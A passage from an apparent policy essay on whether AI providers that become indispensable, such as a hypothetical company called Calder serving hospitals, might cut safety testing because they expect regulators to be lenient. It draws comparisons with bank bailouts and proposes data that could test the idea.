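These promises also have a time-inconsistency problem. The House resolution is nonbinding (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*), and a later Congress facing a crash could ignore it. Even a binding ban on bailouts would not affect safety enforcement, because a regulator that is lenient toward Calder spends no public money.

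A ban on bailouts could make leniency more likely. If a withdrawal order bankrupted Calder, the hospitals would need someone to fund the service until they had moved off it. Casar's resolution opposes special federal help to keep insolvent AI companies operating, and officials might take that to include a wind-down. If the regulator could not pay for an orderly exit, it would have another reason not to order the withdrawal. Congress could avoid this by allowing money for essential users while refusing any to owners and lenders.

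Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. This would remove private owners who might profit from skipping tests, but a government that owned a provider, or held shares in one, could lose money whenever its own regulator withdrew a model.

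### Whether to call AI critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes designating AI infrastructure as a critical infrastructure sector. This would not exempt anyone from a safety order, but a provider could cite the designation to a regulator as proof that its service must not stop, and hospitals might take it as a promise that the service would continue. The Financial Stability Board gave a similar warning about calling a bank's services critical.

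The experience of large banks suggests that an official label need not raise expectations of a rescue. The banks that Berndt and colleagues studied are officially labeled "globally systemically important", yet lenders came to expect fewer bailouts. But the label also brought extra capital requirements and resolution planning. If Congress gives AI companies a special status, it should attach comparable duties, such as a tested wind-down plan and money set aside to carry it out. Without the label, the hospitals would be just as dependent on the provider, and the regulator might know less about which of them could not cope without it.

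### Evidence about safety work

None of these remarks and proposals shows that an AI developer has tested less because it expected leniency. Friar was talking about finance, Schmid about debt, and the opponents of bailouts about insolvency.

Events in 2026 gave providers some reason not to expect leniency. In both the Pentagon's ban on Claude and the June order against Anthropic, officials acted against a provider despite the disruption, although neither case involved an established breach of a safety obligation. But federal agencies kept buying from Microsoft after its security failures. A manager at Calder could find support for either expectation.

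The AI laws themselves are too new to help, because providers have had little chance to learn how regulators will use them.

### What else keeps a provider careful

A provider may test thoroughly even if it expects no action from its regulator. Hospitals might refuse to buy from a company with a bad safety record, and victims might sue. Engineers can object to a release or leave for a competitor. OpenAI twice chose to pause some of its own development in 2026.

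Growth also gives a provider more to lose. If Calder became ten times as valuable, a withdrawal might cost it €400 million instead of €40 million. With the other figures unchanged, the tests would be worth running if the chance of withdrawal were above 4%, instead of 40%. An indispensable company may therefore stay careful even though the regulator will probably spare it. The owners of a zombie bank lack this reason to be careful because they have already lost their stake.

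In Calder's case, each of these pressures is weaker than it looks. The hospitals that can't leave have as little choice as the regulator, so Calder's reputation matters mainly to customers who have yet to sign. A lawsuit works like a fine only if victims can prove what the model did. Competition can reward a provider for releasing early as well as for being safe. Calder's staff knew about the bypass but told nobody outside the company.

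A stronger objection is that companies embed themselves in their customers' work because it is profitable, and would do so without any plan to escape regulation. Calder would connect its model to hospital records even if no regulator existed, since customers like the convenience and rarely switch afterwards. *How Big Tech Becomes Ungovernable*, a forum post, describes companies that become "too big to govern" as they spread across many markets. Expanding costs them little, while leaving is expensive for users and governments.

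Deep integration is therefore poor evidence that a provider is seeking leniency. Even if Calder wasn't seeking it, the regulator still can't credibly threaten withdrawal, because the disruption would be the same. But safety is then less certain to suffer. A provider that became indispensable while pursuing revenue may never have considered what its regulator would do, and may not have cut its testing.

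### Data that would decide it

The most direct evidence would come from inside the companies. A board paper that recommended cutting tests because the hospitals could not switch providers would answer the question for that company. Lawsuits can make such documents public, and California's case against OpenAI might produce some, although it concerns other allegations.

For broader evidence, researchers would need the same measurements from several providers over several years. Useful measurements include the staff and computing time spent on safety tests, the days allowed for testing before each release, and the time taken to fix known flaws. Regulators could require providers to report these in a standard form. Researchers could then see whether providers tested less as more essential users came to depend on them.

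A fall in testing would not prove that the prospect of leniency had made a company less careful, since the company might also test less because its methods had improved or a rival was about to release a better model. Researchers would learn more from an event that suddenly changed what providers expect, such as a court ruling that removed a regulator's power to withdraw models. If fear of withdrawal had been keeping providers careful, those whose customers can easily leave should cut their testing most, because providers with captive customers would already have expected leniency.

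The missing market price could come from insurance that covers hospitals against losing a model to a regulator's order. A low premium for Calder's model might mean that insurers trusted Calder's safety work, or that they expected the regulator to spare the company whatever it did. Researchers would have to separate these two explanations, as Berndt and colleagues separated the risk of insolvency from the chance of a bailout. Their study used years of prices for large banks, but there are only a few large AI providers, so a single unusual company could change the result.
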